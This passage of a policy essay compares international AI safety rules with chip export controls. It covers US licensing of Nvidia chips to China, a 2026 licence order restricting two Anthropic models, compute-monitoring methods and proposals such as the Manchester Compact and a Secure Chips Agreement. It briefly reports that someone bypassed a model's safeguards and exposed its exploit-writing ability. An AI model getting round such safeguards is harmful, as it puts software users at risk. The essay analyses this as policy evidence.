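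Governments may still overestimate the burden of safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri thinks the belief is wrong, partly because a lead does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But that figure also supports the belief, since a developer whose rivals are only months behind could lose its lead during even a short delay for testing. Whoever is right, ministers act on the burden they expect, so an estimate of the actual burden of testing may not predict which countries will require it.

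### Where the comparison with export controls breaks

The exposure claim concerns sales to a target country, but a safety rule that applies to every developer has no target. A government that joins such a rule therefore has less reason to fear retaliation of the kind China threatened against Japan. A rule can still have unnamed targets, as with the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founders had four states in mind.

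A country that joins a coalition around AI safety rules may have to fear the United States instead. Abiri describes Washington pressing allies to adopt its deregulatory stance. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Fear of American displeasure, which gave countries a reason to join the chip controls, can be a reason to stay out of a safety coalition.

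The costs also fall on a state's own developers and users. A toolmaker can often find another buyer for its machine, but a developer cannot sell a model that its government has not let it train. For such a model, the share of sales that firms cannot redirect (a term in the decision rule set out earlier) is close to 100 per cent. That share is much lower under a testing duty, because the developer can still sell the model once it passes.

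A state can benefit from a safety rule even if nobody else adopts it, which is rarely true of an export control. Testing the models that domestic companies release makes them safer for the public, although people still face risks from models built abroad. This may help explain why the EU acted without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Firms could still move their training to a country without rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven". This would have much the same effect as backfilling.

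The biggest difference between AI safety rules and the chip controls is that the states best placed to lead on safety rules are also the most exposed to their costs. With the chip controls, Washington asked allies to give up sales that American firms had largely given up already. If it proposed limits on frontier training, those limits would cost American companies more than those of any ally. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the Stanford figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

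### How Washington treated its own firms

Nvidia's sales to China show how a lead state weighs its own losses. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200. Under a rule of 13 January 2026, officials consider each application to sell China the H200 and similar chips on its merits (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Before that, a licence was unlikely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

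The Treasury, like Nvidia, also earns money from each sale the government licenses. On 14 January the White House imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips of the same performance. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, chips made abroad must enter the United States and incur that tariff before they can go on to China.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved licences to export 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about 26 per cent of the 3.4 million companies had requested. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear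 Nvidia H200 Exports to China*) that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Very few of these chips arrived. The released records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that an American official said in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, and that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had gone there. China was also limiting the trade. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The two firms had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, and Chinese-made chips had by then taken over the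 market.

The administration became more lenient as American firms lost the Chinese market, whereas the exposure claim, if it applied to lead states as well as third countries, would predict stricter controls. Like Britain and Japan in 1957, the administration seems to have cared more about sales it hoped to regain than about those it still had. Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Forkast offers another explanation, that the mixture of approvals and threatened bans is mostly signalling and negotiating leverage. Congress moved toward stricter controls in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act. That fits the exposure claim's reasoning, since a ban would by then have cost little in current sales, but the smuggling scandal explains the timing at least as well.

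Washington has also restricted an American AI developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those working legally in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that somebody had bypassed the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

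Anthropic's sales had not fallen before this order, and the order was not aimed solely at one rival state. It is good evidence that a lead state will impose heavy costs on its own industry when officials see an urgent danger. But the restriction on Fable lasted 19 days, and the halt to H20 sales lasted three months. The Fable restriction may have ended because Anthropic's tighter safeguards removed the danger, rather than because of commercial pressure. Still, in neither case did Washington keep a costly limit on a leading American company for as long as a safety agreement would require.

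### Agreeing early

If countries join when their exposure is low, governments should agree on AI rules now, before more of them have AI industries to protect. The quantum controls show that early agreement is possible, but not that low exposure caused it. Delay would quickly raise the stakes, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would multiply by 8 to 43 in three years.

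Most countries have no frontier developer, so a limit on training would cost them little today. Their agreement would also achieve little, just as an EU country that makes no quantum parts changes little by controlling them. The United States and China have a lot to lose from limits on current models, but less from limits on models that nobody has built. A ban on training runs a hundred times larger than any so far would cost developers no current revenue. Similarly, the refusal of an EUV licence in 2019 cost ASML one order. But developers have raised money on the promise of better models, so they would fight such a ban harder than their current sales suggest.

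An early rule can also be more burdensome than members expected, as the surveillance software controls of 2013 were. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the EU's threshold would cross it in about 20 months. A rule that covers a handful of companies at first would cover many more unless members raised the threshold.

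Governments would also struggle to check compliance. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or enforce AI rules. Some are available now, such as cloud companies' billing records and measurements of power use. One type of software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to hide what they are doing. The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed, including counters inside chips that record how much computing each chip has done, and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model.

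Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the tools would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip production may be too spread out for a few governments to insist on such counters. Countries that reach an agreement sooner will have to rely largely on what developers report about themselves, as the EU does now. Downs and his colleagues would expect an agreement without checks or penalties to require little beyond what members already do.

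### Waiting for a decline

If, instead, states join only after their exposure has fallen, waiting will fail because exposure to AI is growing. South Korea's central bank, for example, found that the country's AI industry increasingly depends on spending by American technology companies. A coalition for any but the least costly AI rules would then have little chance until the industry shrank.

The record does not show that trade with the target must shrink before countries join export controls. West Germany cancelled pipe contracts in 1962, and the Netherlands and Japan agreed to controls in 2023 without any clear fall in their sales. A growing AI industry therefore does not rule out agreement on safety rules, but someone has to give countries another reason to join.

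In several earlier cases, countries joined export controls because of American pressure. Similar pressure for AI safety rules would require a powerful lead state that wants them, and Washington has recently pushed allies towards less regulation. Britain wants an agreement but controls no chokepoint comparable to American chip technology. Compensation looks more promising than pressure. Finland and Singapore received easier access to American technology after they agreed to protect it, and the 2024 American quantum rule offered exemptions to countries with equivalent controls.

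Alarm can also make governments accept costs. CoCom extended its lists after the Korean War began, and penalties rose after the Toshiba affair. The order to Anthropic followed the discovery of a specific danger. Supporters of AI rules are therefore more likely to succeed if they wait for an alarming incident than if they wait for the industry to shrink, but waiting for an incident means accepting the harm it does.

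A boom can even lower the cost of supply limits to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment, because their order books are full, as ASML's were in early 2023, and they can sell to other buyers instead. It does not lower the cost of limits on training in this way, because a ban on a model stops its developer from selling it to anyone.

### Four proposals

Recent proposals combine the three kinds of rule in different ways. Britain is seeking a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, and Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would trade chips for safety rules. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips. Its June 2026 order imposing the licence requirement on Anthropic was never meant to form a coalition, but it shows what a government can do without one.

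| Proposal | Who pays | What joiners receive | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Developers | Help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which it also offers more widely | No penalty announced |
| 2025 tier rule | American chip sellers and buyers in restricted countries | Preferential access for 18 close allies | Caps for most, near-total restriction for countries under arms embargo |
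| Licence requirement on Anthropic | Anthropic and its users | Nothing to join, though approved partners regained access | Loss of access until the department relented |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Developers in member states, and chip sellers that lose buyers | The most advanced AI chips | No large purchases of those chips |

### Principles without penalties

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. AI must serve the public and stay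 out of the hands of bad actors. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and the group's leaders will meet in Manchester that November.

The duties to disclose and to accept checks are among the least expensive. The principle of control could cost far more if it came to require developers to prove they can control a model before training it. Governments can endorse that principle without deciding what it requires, so the exposure claim would predict easy agreement on the principles and resistance to the details, especially from the United States and China.

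Countries that join would get little they could not get otherwise. Burnham offered other countries and developers the expertise of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, without making the offer conditional on signing. The announcement mentions no penalty for staying out. The G20 also works by consensus and includes Russia, so Britain could face the same problem as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has blocked additions to its control lists.

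Britain wants international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States did the reverse in October 2022, when it restricted its own chip toolmakers before other countries had agreed to restrict theirs. If Martin is right that a leader's own sacrifice helps persuade others to join, Britain would have a stronger case with a law already in force. But the government may fear that companies would leave, and a British law would bind few of the leading developers.

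Some developers may want the rules. Burnham said that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. A company that slows down alone can lose customers, but it would lose fewer under a rule that also binds its competitors. That would make the compact easier to join than revenue alone suggests. But Burnham's account is second-hand, and a company that supports guardrails in general may not support a particular one.

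### Access on Washington's terms

The tier rule of January 2025 limited exports of chips and the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the files needed to run them. Most countries were in the middle tier, which capped how much computing power they could import. The rule aimed to spread American AI to trusted users while keeping it from rivals, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Allies in the middle tier objected. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

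The rule never fully applied, so it provides no evidence on whether countries would have changed their laws to move up. Access to chips gives governments a reason to adopt safety rules only if adopting them can earn that access. Austria and Switzerland earned licensing benefits in the 1980s by cooperating on controls. Sorting countries largely by how close their ties to Washington are rewards longtime partners for what they have already done and gives the rest a reason to look for other suppliers.

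The rescission also fits the idea that the lead state is the most exposed, since American companies would have lost sales in dozens of countries subject to caps. The change of president also explains it, because the new administration objected to much of its predecessor's AI policy, including rules that cost exporters nothing.

The order to Anthropic had no published criteria and at first no exemption for allies, so a foreign government could do nothing to qualify for access. Businesses in allied countries lost access without notice or compensation. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite the alliance. Swedish firms reacted similarly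 in the 1980s, trying to design American parts out of their products.

Users can also turn to Chinese models that anyone may download and run. In a British and American test in July 2026, one of these, Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. People who lose access to an American model can therefore switch to a weaker one, and a release limit that only one country adopts will lose its effect as these substitutes improve. China could also restrict its own companies' models, and countries that rely on them would then lose access too.

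### Chips in exchange for rules

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to solving the problem of growing exposure. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that a new international AI agency had found to follow its safety rules. A country that failed the review could apply again later. Newer chips would soon make any stockpile obsolete, so a member that stopped complying would fall behind.

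Chips are an input to AI, so a country with a larger AI industry loses more when it cannot buy them. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $1,000 million a year. Joining the safety rules would cost them 5 per cent of that, or $50 million, while staying out and losing foreign chips would cost them 40 per cent, or $400 million. Joining therefore leaves them $350 million better off, and if the industry grows tenfold, $3,500 million better off. In this example, greater exposure to AI makes the country more willing to join, whereas the exposure claim predicts that greater sales to a target make a country less willing.

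The reasoning fails for a country that can make its own chips. If domestic chips replaced nine-tenths of what the country lost, staying out would cost it only $40 million, less than following the rules would. China is moving toward making its own chips, so the offer will be worth less to Beijing each year. This is a better reason to act early than the growth of AI industries, because the offer's value depends on how soon buyers can do without the chips.

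The supplier countries would lose less trade than under an ordinary export control, since any buyer could regain access by complying. Belfield estimates that the chips in question make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. That share understates the cost to sellers, because these chips are among the most expensive. The agreement would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. As of 2024, South Korea and Taiwan had not adopted matching controls on chipmaking tools, although Belfield, writing that year, treated all five countries as partners in the existing controls. South Korea might also fear Chinese retaliation against its memory plants if China were among the countries refused chips.

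Belfield expects smuggling, and complaints that the agreement unfairly divides the world into those who may have the technology and those who may not. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield answers the objection that it would antagonise China by arguing that existing controls deny China these chips altogether, while the agreement would give it a way to obtain them. The H200 decision has weakened that argument, because Washington now offers some of the access that the agreement would have exchanged for safety rules, in return for a 25 per cent duty and checks on the buyers.

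The first step would be a registry of who owns each advanced chip. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC, would be enough to start one. The registry would cost those companies little and would not need the on-chip counters that Ansari expects to take years. But the later stages depend on governments refusing chips to countries that do not comply, and those refusals would cost American companies the most.
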